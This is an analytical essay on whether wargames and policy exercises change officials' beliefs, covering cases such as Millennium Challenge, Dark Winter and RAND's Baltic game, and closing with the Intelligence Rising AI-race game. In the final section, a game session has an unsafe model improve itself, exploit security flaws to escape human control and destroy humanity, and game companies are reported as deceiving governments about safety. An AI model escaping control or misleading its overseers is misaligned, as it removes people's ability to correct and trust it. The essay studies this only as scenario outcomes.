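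Perla and McGrady cite Pam as a game that did not seem to help. That is too harsh on the players, because two days before Katrina landed a FEMA briefing compared it with Pam and warned that it would be worse. These officials had kept the lesson. It is less clear that it had reached the top, since President George W. Bush said on 1 September that he didn't think anybody had anticipated the breach of the levees. (Pam's water went over the levees, not through them, but the city flooded either way.)

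The evacuation before the storm went much better, and more than a million people got out. Louisiana had redesigned its traffic plan after people fleeing Hurricane Ivan jammed the roads in September 2004. The state had therefore finished the work that a real failure showed to be necessary, but it had not finished several tasks that an exercise showed to be necessary. This is only one comparison, so it cannot prove much.

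### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019, with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. The participants found that the government lacked the money, masks and other equipment to respond, and they did not know whether the health department or FEMA was in charge. The department had a draft report by October, and the new coronavirus reached the United States in January 2020.

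Little changed in between. The president signed an order in September to modernise flu vaccines, but this was only a month after the main session, and the order did nothing about masks. The national stockpile still had not replaced most of the masks it had handed out in the 2009 flu pandemic. In March 2020, in the middle of the emergency, the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA, which showed that the confusion the exercise had exposed remained.

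In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Dougherty, a former Pentagon strategist who designs and plays wargames, says he thinks the findings of the pandemic exercises failed to reach or persuade key policymakers. He describes many games as echo chambers poorly connected to the people who could act, and says the energy they generate "decays quickly". He also suspects that some of the pandemic exercises were only guided discussions, without urgency or consequences.

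This fits Crimson Contagion only in part. The health officials who ran it also led the early response to COVID-19, so the findings did reach important people. But those officials could not refill a stockpile in five months without new money, or settle by themselves which department would lead. A better story might have moved the White House or Congress, as Dougherty hopes, but his remedy assumes that the main problem was a lack of attention. The government did not act on the exercise quickly. Because the interval was so short, the case is a better test of whether a government can do that than of whether officials remember exercises.

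### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Dark Winter looks like the opposite case. On 22 and 23 June 2001, four research institutes gathered former senior officials at Andrews Air Force Base to play the National Security Council during a smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The country had about 12 million usable doses of vaccine. After 13 simulated days, 16,000 people in 25 states had smallpox, and the players had nearly run out of vaccine.

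Within eighteen months of the exercise, the government had ordered enough vaccine for the whole population and announced a programme to vaccinate soldiers and health workers. Other events in the same period make it less clear that the exercise led to these decisions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | The government orders 40 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine |
| June 2001 | Dark Winter |
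| 11 September 2001 | Terrorists attack New York and Washington |
| 18 September 2001 | Someone posts the first letters containing anthrax, which eventually kill five people |
| 20 September 2001 | Dark Winter's organisers brief Vice President Dick Cheney |
| October and November 2001 | The health department seeks a dose for every American and orders another 155 million |
| December 2002 | President Bush announces the vaccination programme, as war with Iraq approaches |

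The government placed the first order for smallpox vaccine before Dark Winter, so somebody there was already worried about the disease. In the eleven weeks between the exercise and the September attacks, the organisers took their findings to Congress, but no large new order followed. The government bought 155 million more doses that autumn, after real attacks, and it probably would not have done so without them.

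The attacks do not fully explain the choice of smallpox, though. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the hijackers used aeroplanes. Once officials knew that somebody was willing to use germs as weapons, they had to decide which germ to fear most, and Dark Winter had depicted a smallpox attack in frightening detail. Other events released the money, and the exercise probably helped to direct it towards smallpox. Even that influence is uncertain, because Cheney and others had also heard intelligence about Soviet and Iraqi smallpox.

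Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise, may have encouraged an exaggerated belief in the danger of a smallpox attack. Its designers assumed that each of the first patients would infect ten others, while epidemiologists working from historical outbreaks have mostly estimated three to six. The government hoped to vaccinate nearly half a million civilian health workers, but fewer than 40,000 accepted. Many of those who declined thought the vaccine's known side effects were a greater danger than an attack that might never come.

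### How to build a game that gives the wanted answer

A designer who chooses a high infection rate may sincerely believe in it, but a game can also be designed to deceive. In October 2017 a group of experienced American wargamers considered how they would design a game to deceive a decision-maker. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) records their answers. They would fill the teams with people whose biases they knew and let the sponsor lead Blue. They would set the scenario's boundaries to exclude alternatives to the favoured idea, for example by leaving cyberattacks out of a game about missile targeting. They would put advocates of the idea on the team that ruled on results, or use a computer model that nobody could inspect. Afterwards, they would omit or slant awkward episodes in the report.

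The group imagined these techniques and did not count how often anyone uses them. It also thought that people often interfere with good intentions, because they are sure they are right and want to keep out anything that might contradict them. Two well-known games show how hard it can be to tell such interference from ordinary management.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, involved 13,500 troops and cost $250 million. Congress ordered the exercise, and U.S. Joint Forces Command organised it to test a concept called "rapid decisive operations" in an imaginary war set in 2007. Blue would use superior information and every kind of national power, diplomatic as well as military, to defeat an enemy quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red's forces in the Persian Gulf.

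Van Riper received an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. He had read that the United States now had a policy of striking first, and he watched a second group of Blue's amphibious ships enter the Gulf, so he attacked before Blue could. He had sent his plans by courier instead of radio, and his airfields signalled to pilots with lights. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Red launched its attacks from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the American battle group in ten minutes.

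The control team ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, wrote that the team had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to carry on. A fault in the computer model favoured Red by preventing Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But a retired naval officer had made his own, much higher estimate of Blue's losses, and when he excluded every hit by those missiles, it fell by only one cruiser.

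His report lists many other restrictions and grades how much each one damaged the test:

| What the control team did | Reason it gave | Damage, in Van Riper's view |
|---|---|---|
| Barred Red's mines and terrorist attacks before the start | It could not adjust Blue's orders in time | Moderate |
| Stopped Red from starting major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Blue had too few staff to play all night | Significant |
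| Refused to let Red use nerve gas | It did not suit the character Van Riper was playing | Significant |
| Took over the direction of Red's forces from 29 July | Blue was not ready for landings that had to match live events | Very significant |
| Scripted a surrender on two of four islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate |

After 29 July, controllers had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. Blue also could not find Red's commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper concluded that from 29 July Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy who could win, and that Millennium Challenge could count only as a training exercise. He had a grievance, because the controllers had taken away his victory and then his command, but he rated several other restrictions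 as minor and quoted messages from the control team that support his main complaint.

General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, defended the event in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said it was an experiment on concepts, not an exercise of current forces. He added that Red could think freely but was "not unconstrained", because the organisers had limited time and certain things they had to accomplish. They could have reset the pieces in a pure simulation, but this event used real troops, whom the services could spare only briefly because of the war in Afghanistan and the defence of the United States.

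The command had good reason to refloat Blue's fleet, because thousands of troops would otherwise have had nothing to do for more than two weeks. It could have recorded the defeat as a result and then restarted. But keeping the troops occupied did not justify taking control of Red away from its commander, because the command needed a thinking enemy to find out whether its concept worked. In its final report, the command called the event the most "realistic assessment of our concepts to date", but admitted elsewhere that controllers had scripted the end.

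It is less clear what the command learned. Kernan sent two of his four main concepts forward for approval and held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, the two whose benefits Van Riper had said he could not see. Kernan blamed unfinished tools and still called effects-based operations a sound idea, so Red's success may not have influenced his decision. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, say that the command's credibility never recovered and that teachers use Millennium Challenge as an example of how not to run a game. Anderson had played on the Red team.

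### RAND's Baltic wargame

RAND's Baltic game had consistent rules and caused no scandal, but a critic argues that it made one conclusion unavoidable. *Preparing for War*, a University of Liège study by Regnier, examines the game, which RAND ran in 2014 and 2015 to simulate a Russian invasion of Estonia and Latvia. About 20 people played NATO and 10 played Russia, on paper maps with 10-kilometre hexagons, and each turn represented 12 hours. Russia had about 25 battalions and NATO had a week's warning. RAND ran the game 24 times and reported that Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga, the two capitals, in 36 to 60 hours. It recommended seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, to defend the region.

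Regnier objects that the players could not negotiate, threaten nuclear retaliation or hit back anywhere else, and that the designers just assumed Russia's goal was to divide NATO. Under these rules, she argues, NATO was sure to lose and more troops were the only possible remedy. She also cites a critic who thought the game ignored the pauses Russia would need to bring up supplies by rail. Russia's failed advance on Kyiv in 2022 somewhat supports that point, though Ukraine had a far larger army than the Baltic states.

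RAND's designers had answers to some of these criticisms. One of them told a US government commission that the aim was a "realistic assessment" of the risks policymakers had accepted. The designers said they had repeated the game in different places with many kinds of military and civilian experts, and they published their method. They also assumed that Russian columns would move at only five miles an hour on an open road, which helped NATO. A RAND researcher told Regnier that the team had at first expected NATO to win easily. If that memory is right, the designers changed their minds, which is some evidence against the idea that they built the game to prove a point.

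The defence works for the narrow question of whether the forces then in the region could stop an invasion, where leaving out diplomacy is reasonable. Repeating the game also helps, but as in the SIGMA games, any mistake in the rules affected every run. The defence works less well for the seven brigades, because the designers had decided before play began whether NATO should try to stop an invasion at the border or deter it by threatening punishment.

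Officials noticed RAND's game. In May 2015 General Petr Pavel, the chairman-elect of NATO's Military Committee, warned that Russia could take the Baltic states in 48 hours. NATO's secretary general sent RAND's report to every member's representative, and RAND played the game with American commands, NATO allies and congressional staff. In February 2016 a member of the House Armed Services Committee asked how to meet the recommendation for seven brigades. General Philip Breedlove, NATO's supreme commander, replied that what a study finds "is tied a lot to how you've been given the problem". Three years later he co-wrote a report that cited the game in support of stronger deterrence.

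At its Warsaw summit in July 2016, NATO decided to send four battalions to Poland and the Baltic states. This was a small fraction of what RAND wanted, since it had called for brigades, which usually contain several battalions each. Regnier admits that RAND's direct influence on the decision is "elusive", and there are good reasons to doubt that it was large. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, the Baltic governments had wanted allied troops for years, and Poland had asked for 10,000. Latvia's defence minister said that NATO already knew about the problem.

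Regnier argues that it does not matter whether the game convinced officials or they were already convinced, because either way it helped them press for troops. That is fair if the question is who benefited from the game, but it does not address whether anyone learned anything. The evidence she collects points mostly to officials who found a striking number to support a case they were already making.

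Regnier also mentions a similar exercise by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Fifty senior American and European officials took part for two days and got similar results, but she found no sign that NATO later used them. She attributes this to the lack of firm recommendations. If playing mattered most, as Perla and McGrady would expect, this exercise should have had more influence. RAND's result spread further, probably because people who had never played the game could repeat its "60 hours" figure.

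### Pressure from bosses, players and sponsors

Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College thinks the usual threat to a game is an important person who wants to help. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin 2014) names three sources of pressure on a game's director: the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. Few of them know how to design games, and their success has led them to overrate their control over events. Many also believe they already know the answer. Downes-Martin points out that investigators of scientific fraud nearly always find this belief, career pressure, and experiments that nobody expects to reproduce exactly. He adds that all three may be present in an important wargame.

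Downes-Martin's evidence is his own experience. He watched a senior officer and a sponsor's representative force changes on a major game halfway through, after which nobody could compare the earlier results with the later ones. In another game, a retired three-star officer kept redesigning the game during play and spoiled the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. Another sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what their boss most wanted from a game, but when he insisted on meeting the boss, the boss flatly contradicted them.

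Most of his remedies come before play begins. The director should meet the sponsor in person and ask four questions in order:

- What do you want?
- Why do you want it?
- Why don't you have it?
- When are you leaving this job?

The third question brings out hidden agendas and earlier failures. The last question matters because a sponsor who leaves before the report is ready cannot use it. The sponsor then signs a short statement of objectives, and the director recruits only senior players who agree to play the game as designed. Downes-Martin also wants funding for games to come from somewhere other than the sponsor. If someone still demands changes during play, the director should stop the game, explain the damage and, if ordered to continue, record in the report who made the change and how it affected the game.

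The 2017 working group also proposed an independent board to review a game's assumptions and design, and independent monitors to watch the play. It would let sponsors play Red but never Blue, so that they have to look for weaknesses in their own idea. The group also advised keeping games as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, to make surprising results easier to accept. This is good advice for persuading sponsors, but it is uncomfortably close to the problem the group was trying to solve.

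These remedies are sensible, but neither paper tests whether they work, and several depend on the goodwill of the people they are meant to restrain. If a director obeys an order and records his objection, the record helps only if someone reads it. Van Riper finished his report three days before Millennium Challenge ended. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after it was requested and after reviews by five agencies. His complaint had been public since 2002, when an Army Times article quoted him.

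## Experiments on whether playing changes what people think

In a few experiments, researchers have compared people who played a game with similar people who did not. Most players were students, including some serving officers.

### What should happen if playing matters

Perla and McGrady base their case for games partly on research about reading. This research suggests that readers at first believe what is on the page and sort fact from fiction a moment later, and that they check less carefully when they do not need to act on what they read. Perla and McGrady call a game a "story-living" experience because players create part of the story and so feel responsible for it in a way that readers do not.

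If people check information more carefully when they have to act on it, players should be harder to convince than readers, because players act on the scenario all day. Perla and McGrady conclude the opposite, that having to act overcomes a player's disbelief. They may be right that acting inside a story differs from acting in real life, but they describe no experiment on players that shows it.

Their theory still makes predictions that researchers can test:

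- Players should change their minds more than people who read the same scenario.
- Players' new beliefs should last longer.
- Players should change more in how bad they think an event would be than in how likely they think it is, because games make people face consequences and neglect probabilities.
- All of this should happen even when the lesson is false.

The last prediction follows from Perla and McGrady's account of Dark Winter. They treat the players' desperation as proof of how powerful the story was, although they think the story exaggerated how easily smallpox spreads. So even strong evidence for the theory would show only that games persuade people, not that officials should believe what they learn from them.

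### Officers at the Naval War College

In autumn 2019 the US Naval War College surveyed students who had played one of its wargames. More than 95% agreed that the game had value, which encouraged the department to run more. But the survey did not test what the players had learned or compare them with anyone else.

Rosen and Kerr ran a better study at the college from 2021 to 2023, described in *Wargaming Preferences* (2024). The students were career officers on courses for middle-ranking and senior leaders. Some played War at Sea, a board game in which two teams plan and fight a campaign such as the Battle of Leyte Gulf in 1944. Each turn, the teams use incomplete information to move their ships, search for the enemy and fire, and umpires rule on the results.

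The college assigns students to seminars at random, except that it mixes the armed services, but instructors decided whether their own seminar would play, and about half of the 17 seminars did. Students answered factual questions before the course reached Leyte Gulf and again after the ordinary lesson on it. The players answered a third time after the game. They scored significantly better than they had before playing, and better than the students who had not played.

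This is decent evidence that the players learned something about Leyte Gulf, but it does not show that playing was the reason. The game added two seminars, or six hours, to the ordinary lesson, and six more hours of reading and argument about the battle might have raised the scores as much. The players were also seeing the test for the third time, and the instructors who chose to run a game may have been more enthusiastic teachers. Even if the game caused all of the improvement, the test covered knowledge of a battle and of military planning. It did not measure whether officers changed their minds about something as uncertain as whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited.

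Rosen and Kerr also studied what the officers thought of wargames as a way to learn. The share of the 35 players who put activities such as wargames among their three favourite methods, out of eight, rose from 40% before the course to 77% afterwards. Among the 63 students who did not play, the share started at 33% and barely changed. All the players answered the second survey, but only 27 of the others did. Rosen and Kerr checked that those who dropped out had started with similar preferences, which is reassuring, but their views at the end of the course are unknown.

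Playing a game made officers want to play more games. This is a change in their attitude to teaching methods, and enjoyment may explain much of it. When the players rated 16 statements from 1 to 5, they agreed most that the game was enjoyable or engaging (4.6). Of the statements in the game's favour, they agreed least that they had already seen or discussed ways it would affect their work outside the college (3.8). They mostly agreed that their opinion of Japan's plan had changed (4.0). This comes closest to a report of belief change, but it relies on players remembering what they used to think.

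People are poor judges of their own learning. Rosen and Kerr cite an experiment in a Harvard physics class in which students felt they had learned less from active exercises, although tests showed they had learned more. An official's sense of how much he learned from a game is therefore weak evidence of how much he actually learned.

The college was pleased enough with the results to require every instructor in the department to use a wargame. This ended the comparison, because no seminars without a wargame remained.

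### A nuclear war game against a folder of articles

In *Education from inside the bunker*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues directly tested attitudes to nuclear war among 141 students at a North American university, whom they randomly assigned to two groups. One group played Defcon, a commercial computer game, for 60 to 75 minutes. Players place missile silos, ships and bombers on a world map, and once the fighting starts, a white flash marks each city they hit, with a count of the dead. The other group spent 45 minutes reading from a folder of 15 recent news articles about nuclear war. Before and after, everyone rated 12 statements from 1 to 5. Two students' answers were incomplete, which left 71 readers and 68 players.

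| Average score | Readers before | Readers after | Players before | Players after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 statements (higher means more negative about nuclear war) | 35.87 | 39.64 | 35.75 | 38.65 |
| "I imagine that there will be a nuclear war in the next 10 years" | 2.92 | 3.15 | 2.88 | 2.76 |
| "I don't think that I would survive a nuclear war" | 3.63 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| All 12 statements, frequent video-game players only | 34.23 | 37.77 | 35.74 | 36.22 |
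| All 12 statements, infrequent video-game players only | 37.60 | 40.36 | 37.92 | 42.38 |

This result doesn't support Perla and McGrady's first prediction. The readers' total rose by 3.8 points and the players' by 2.9. Waddington and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03 (the probability of a gap at least this large if the game and the articles worked equally well). But the test statistic they give, an F of 2.04, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It is therefore safer to conclude that the articles worked about as well as the game, rather than better.

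The rise in both groups is hard to interpret because the second questionnaire used different wording to stop students from repeating their earlier answers. In both groups, students became more inclined to say thinking about nuclear war had depressed them, but less inclined to say they worried about it a lot. Some of these changes probably come from the new wording. The comparison between groups doesn't have this problem, since both answered the same questions.

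The groups moved in opposite directions on two statements. Readers came to think nuclear war more likely and their own survival less doubtful, while players moved slightly the other way on both. Waddington and colleagues suggest that the game made nuclear war look so terrible that players expected governments to avoid it. This fits the prediction that games change people's sense of consequences more than their sense of probability. But the changes in the players' views were too small to be statistically significant, and with 12 statements to compare, one or two differences could easily appear by chance.

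Students who seldom played video games reacted more strongly to Defcon than to the articles, while frequent players hardly reacted to it. If that result held up, games would work better on senior officials than on the students who usually take part in experiments, since few ministers regularly play strategy games. But only 13 infrequent players were given Defcon, so the result justifies little more than another study.

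Defcon is also an imperfect test of the theory. Its players cannot avoid the war, so they have less reason to feel responsible for it, and they do not have to justify their choices to colleagues as officials in a role-playing game would. Several of the 20 players Waddington and colleagues interviewed said the map made them feel detached from what they were doing. The designers intended this detachment, but it is nearly the opposite of the responsibility that Perla and McGrady expect players to feel.

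### Studies of professional players

The MIT games of 1958 to 1964 came much closer to what Perla and McGrady have in mind. Of the 82 former players who answered Barringer and Whaley, 36 worked for the government, mostly in the armed forces. About 65% of those asked called their involvement extreme or intense. About 77% thought playing would help a decision-maker see more options in a similar crisis. Yet in Barringer and Whaley's small comparison, people who had played a crisis did not clearly differ from others in what they expected from it.

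Mandel (1977), in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, criticised early studies of this kind for misusing players' reactions and for "demand characteristics", cues that tell people which answer a researcher hopes for. He used records of games at MIT and RAND, a series with students at Yale, and two games he had directed as a summer intern at the CIA. He counted features of the teams' decision-making in each period of play and tested whether they changed as the game went on. He concluded that gaming improves decision-making in crises.

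This was a better measure than asking players whether they had benefited, but it concerned skill rather than belief. Teams may also work better by the end of a game because their members have got used to each other, which could happen in a long meeting too. Mandel assumed that games could reveal players' distorted images of an adversary but not correct them, because those images came from "deep-seated belief structures". This contradicts Perla and McGrady. He did not test the assumption, though it is central to whether a game could teach an official anything about Moscow or Beijing.

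Mandel found that experts and non-experts played alike in the Yale games, and that the Yale results resembled those from MIT and RAND. He inferred that researchers do not always need professional players. Pauly's archival study, however, found that senior players were far more reluctant than students to use nuclear weapons. Both may be right, because seniority may have little effect on how a team sees a crisis but a large effect on what it is willing to do. If so, researchers can use students to test whether playing adds anything to reading, but students are a poor guide to what officials believe before a game or how firmly they believe it.

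Confidence is the least studied of these outcomes, although Levy's definition of learning includes becoming less sure of a belief. The Defcon questionnaire asked students how strongly they agreed with each statement, so a student who moved from 3 to 4 on the likelihood of war might have raised her estimate or become surer of the one she already had.

### What playing adds to reading

A hypothetical example shows why the comparison with readers matters. A group of officials puts the risk of some disaster at 20% on average before an exercise and 35% after playing. A second group also starts at 20%, reads the same scenario without playing, and finishes at 30%.

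The players' result rose by 15 percentage points, and the result for people who read the material without playing rose by 10, so playing itself added 5. If the organisers surveyed only the players, they could not tell that two thirds of the rise came from the reading material.

Some of those 10 points may not have come from the scenario either. If alarming news broke during the week of the exercise, both groups probably heard it. Researchers could measure the effect of the news by adding a third group that neither played nor read. If that group's estimate rose from 20% to 24%, the news would account for 4 points and reading for 6, while playing would still account for 5.

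An effect of 5 points is also hard to detect, because individual officials will react very differently. If their changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial needs about 140 players and 140 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A trial with a dozen people in each group would probably miss it. Small studies that find no clear result are therefore weak evidence that playing does nothing.

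### When a disaster in a game is evidence

People may change their minds more or less than a game justifies. One of the students who played Defcon rightly objected that "from the game you cannot make assumptions that nuclear war will be possible", since Defcon always ends in nuclear war.

In a second illustration, also with invented numbers, an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the world is dangerous, meaning that a certain kind of crisis would probably get out of control. She attends an exercise that ends in disaster because the organisers scripted it that way. They would have scripted the same ending if the world were safe, so the ending is no evidence about whether it is dangerous, and she should still think the chance is 20%.

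Now suppose she plays a wargame with free play instead. Games like this one end in disaster with a probability of 0.8 if the world is dangerous and 0.4 if it is safe. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 are dangerous, and the game ends in disaster in 16 of those. The other 80 are safe, and it ends in disaster in 32 of those. That makes 48 disasters, of which 16 happen in dangerous worlds. If her game ends in disaster, she should raise her estimate to 16 out of 48, or about 33%:

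(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.33

If her game ends peacefully, she should lower her estimate to 4 out of 52, or about 8%. A disaster in free play can be evidence of danger only because the game could have ended peacefully, which would have lowered her estimate.

The result depends on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.4, and nobody knows the true ratio for a game about nuclear war. It may well be close to one. If American officials playing the Red team would escalate about as often whatever the real adversary was like, a disaster in the game should hardly change anyone's estimate.

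A scripted exercise can teach an official facts about her own government, or give her true information in the scenario. But she should not conclude from the ending alone that the disaster is more likely than she thought.

Repeating a game provides less evidence when one designer runs every session, because the runs share the same rules and often the same control team. If the runs in the illustration were independent, a second disaster would raise her estimate from 33% to 50%, a third to 67%, and ten in a row to more than 99%. But if the designer's assumption about how quickly a crisis escalates determines every ending, the first disaster already reveals that assumption. The other nine add no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 33%.

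Most real series fall between these extremes because new players bring some new information. The Hoover Institution says a good analytic game needs enough runs and, as a separate requirement, control of bias in the scenario and rules. More runs help show whether a result depended on a few unusual players. To control bias, the sponsor needs another designer, preferably one who expects the opposite result.

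### A trial with officials

Researchers will never get to assign presidents to groups at random, but war colleges already do this with officers who may later advise presidents. To make its study a proper experiment, the Naval War College only needed to choose at random which seminars played first, instead of letting the instructors choose. The remaining seminars could have played after the last questionnaire, so that everyone played and the college could adopt the game without losing its comparison group.

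A trial on beliefs about nuclear war or advanced AI could work the same way. Before it starts, officials privately write down how likely they think a few events are, a range showing how sure they are, and how they would divide a fixed budget among several ways to reduce the risk. They also take a short factual test. Organisers ask about enjoyment separately, at the end, so that they cannot confuse it with the other measures.

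One third of the seminars then play the game. Another third spend the same number of hours reading and discussing a record of one of those games, including how it ended. Both groups learn about the same events, but only the players make decisions. The last third have their normal classes, as a control for the effect of the news.

The players should answer the questions again both before and after the debriefing. In Rosen and Kerr's study, officers thought they had learned most from playing and least from the debriefing, whereas most researchers believe that the debriefing is where people learn. If beliefs change only after the organisers have explained what the game meant, the explanation probably changed them.

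At least two designers with opposing views should build the games. In some seminars, officials could play a version with two scripted endings, where a coin toss decides whether the crisis ends in disaster or passes. Neither ending would be evidence about the world. If the officials who went through the disaster came out more worried than the others, the difference would measure how much a vivid story can change people's minds without giving them a reason, which is the danger Perla and McGrady warn about.

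Six months later, someone unconnected with the game asks everyone the same questions in the same words. The delay could change the result. Rosen and Kerr cite a study by Adam Wunische in which a lecture and a simulation both taught students something, but only those in the simulation retained it. Suppose the readers in the first illustration had fallen back from 30% to 22% after six months, and the players only from 35% to 30%. The difference between the groups would then be 8 points instead of 5. If both groups had returned to 20%, the exercise would have had no lasting effect on their beliefs.

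At follow-up, researchers should also ask what the officials have done since, such as rewriting a plan or requesting a briefing, and check the answers with their offices where possible. The researchers need replies from nearly everyone, including officials who never played and have little reason to respond.

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. People in the same seminar influence each other, so 15 officials who played together provide less information than 15 who played in separate games. If a tenth of the variation in their answers comes from which seminar they were in, each group needs about 340 people instead of 140, or 23 seminars of 15. Three such groups would need about four times as many seminars as the Naval War College had in its study. Several colleges could run that many together in a year, or one college could run them over several years. Leaving out the group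 that neither plays nor reads would reduce the number of seminars by a third and keep the most important comparison, between players and readers.

There are too few cabinet members to run a trial on them alone. But before any exercise for senior officials, including AI exercises like the recent ones, the organisers could ask each player to write down a few probability estimates and seal them, then ask again six months later. This would show whether the estimates had changed, though without a comparison group it could not show that the game was the cause. For Weinberger, nobody can now establish even whether his views changed after the 1983 game.

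## Games about a race to advanced AI, 2018 to 2026

Intelligence Rising, in which rival governments and companies try to build advanced AI, is the best documented of the AI exercises. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea after visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, where he joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. The role-play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's description of the game.

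In the first versions, players chose their own roles and could take any action. A facilitator decided the outcomes, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world, as Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox acknowledged in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). That year, they and other researchers added fixed teams and rules.

### How Intelligence Rising works

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard game with four teams. Two represent governments, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. The companies were originally Alphabet and Tencent, but players may now represent OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Most sessions have 8 to 12 players and last four or five hours.

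Each team has a budget and three kinds of power, called soft, hard and cyber. A technology tree shows which research depends on which. One branch covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. The fourth and highest level is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI and would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

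A round usually represents two years and goes like this:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Without knowing what the others will do, each team chooses two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among projects on the tree.
3. Each team decides whether to keep its policy actions or its research secret.
4. The facilitator, who does the work of a control team, decides the results of all the moves at once. Everyone hears about the public moves, but only the team concerned hears about a secret one.

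A government limited to two policy actions cannot deal with everything at once. Secrecy lets a company race ahead in private while promising a government that it will be careful. The facilitator weighs the teams' powers when deciding whether an action succeeds, and dice add some luck. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI "talent" it had put into a project.

Games have typically continued until somebody builds radically transformative AI. The facilitator then judges how safe the AI is, and the designers admit that facilitators have done this differently. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but in some outcomes everyone loses.

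The designers call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, though by the UK Ministry of Defence's definition it is also a wargame.

### A game in Paris

A reporter followed a session in Paris for the TIME article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Ross Gruetzemacher, a professor at Wichita State University and one of the game's designers, moderated. An hour into play, the year in the game was 2026 and the American team had decided to block all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes the world's most advanced chips.

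This was the facilitator's judgement, since rules cannot cover every action players might invent. Another facilitator could have reasoned that China would hesitate to fight over factories that war might destroy.

A series of breakthroughs in the game had brought human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team had spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned the players that a catastrophe would happen sooner or later, but that the world might have a chance if they cooperated. The teams kept racing, and in 2027 one of them deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and eventually wiped out humanity with new nanotechnology.

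The players chose to race and to neglect safety. But the technology tree put human-level AI within their reach by 2027, and the moderator apparently decided what the unsafe model would do. He had also told the players what might save them, which is more intervention than the UK Ministry of Defence recommends. Their failure to act on this is hard to interpret, because the game asks people to act as the leaders they represent would. They may have agreed with Gruetzemacher privately and still thought that the US and Chinese governments would race.

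### What the designers concluded from 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who first released their study as a 2024 preprint of the same title, asked three questions about them:

- What do decision-makers need to know about the role of AI over the next ten years?
- Which storylines, strategies and kinds of behaviour kept recurring?
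- How had running the games changed the facilitators' own views?

The evidence came mostly from the three facilitators' memories. They had filled in a form about how play went for only 17 of the 43 games, and had written reports to clients on about a quarter. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms as a reminder. Each facilitator then answered the three questions alone, before they all sorted the answers into groups. Working separately at first was a sensible precaution, but the facilitators had been swapping lessons for years, as they point out, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

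They remembered that companies raced each other in most games, and often neglected safety while assuring governments that they took it seriously. Governments usually reacted to problems late, and their policies soon went out of date. A government that thought it was losing the race sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, was among the most common events, and the victims often learned only near the end of the game that they had lost their lead.

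Games went better when governments coordinated or when players paused development before reaching AGI, though the facilitators thought a pause "perhaps less realistic". At least one team championed safety in almost every game, but this did not guarantee a good ending.

The study has serious limits, most of them disclosed in the paper. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and they say they steered its stories both knowingly and unknowingly. They found players largely by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games were held at conferences, all of them effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, such as companies, think tanks and university courses, and the paper's list of these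 groups has no category for governments. The study therefore provides little evidence of how serving officials would play.

### Which patterns come from the rules

Some of these patterns owe a lot to how the designers built the game.

| Pattern | What in the game favours it | What the players added |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act first | Governments chose late and unimaginative policies |
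| Teams race towards the most advanced AI | Each advance opens the way to the next, and each team has its own way to win | They kept paying for research even when its value was unclear |
| Thieves take AI secrets | Teams have cyber power and can act secretly | They often failed to protect their systems |
| Cooperation leads to better endings | There are outcomes in which everyone loses, and the facilitator judges how safe the AI is | Some overcame the urge to compete |
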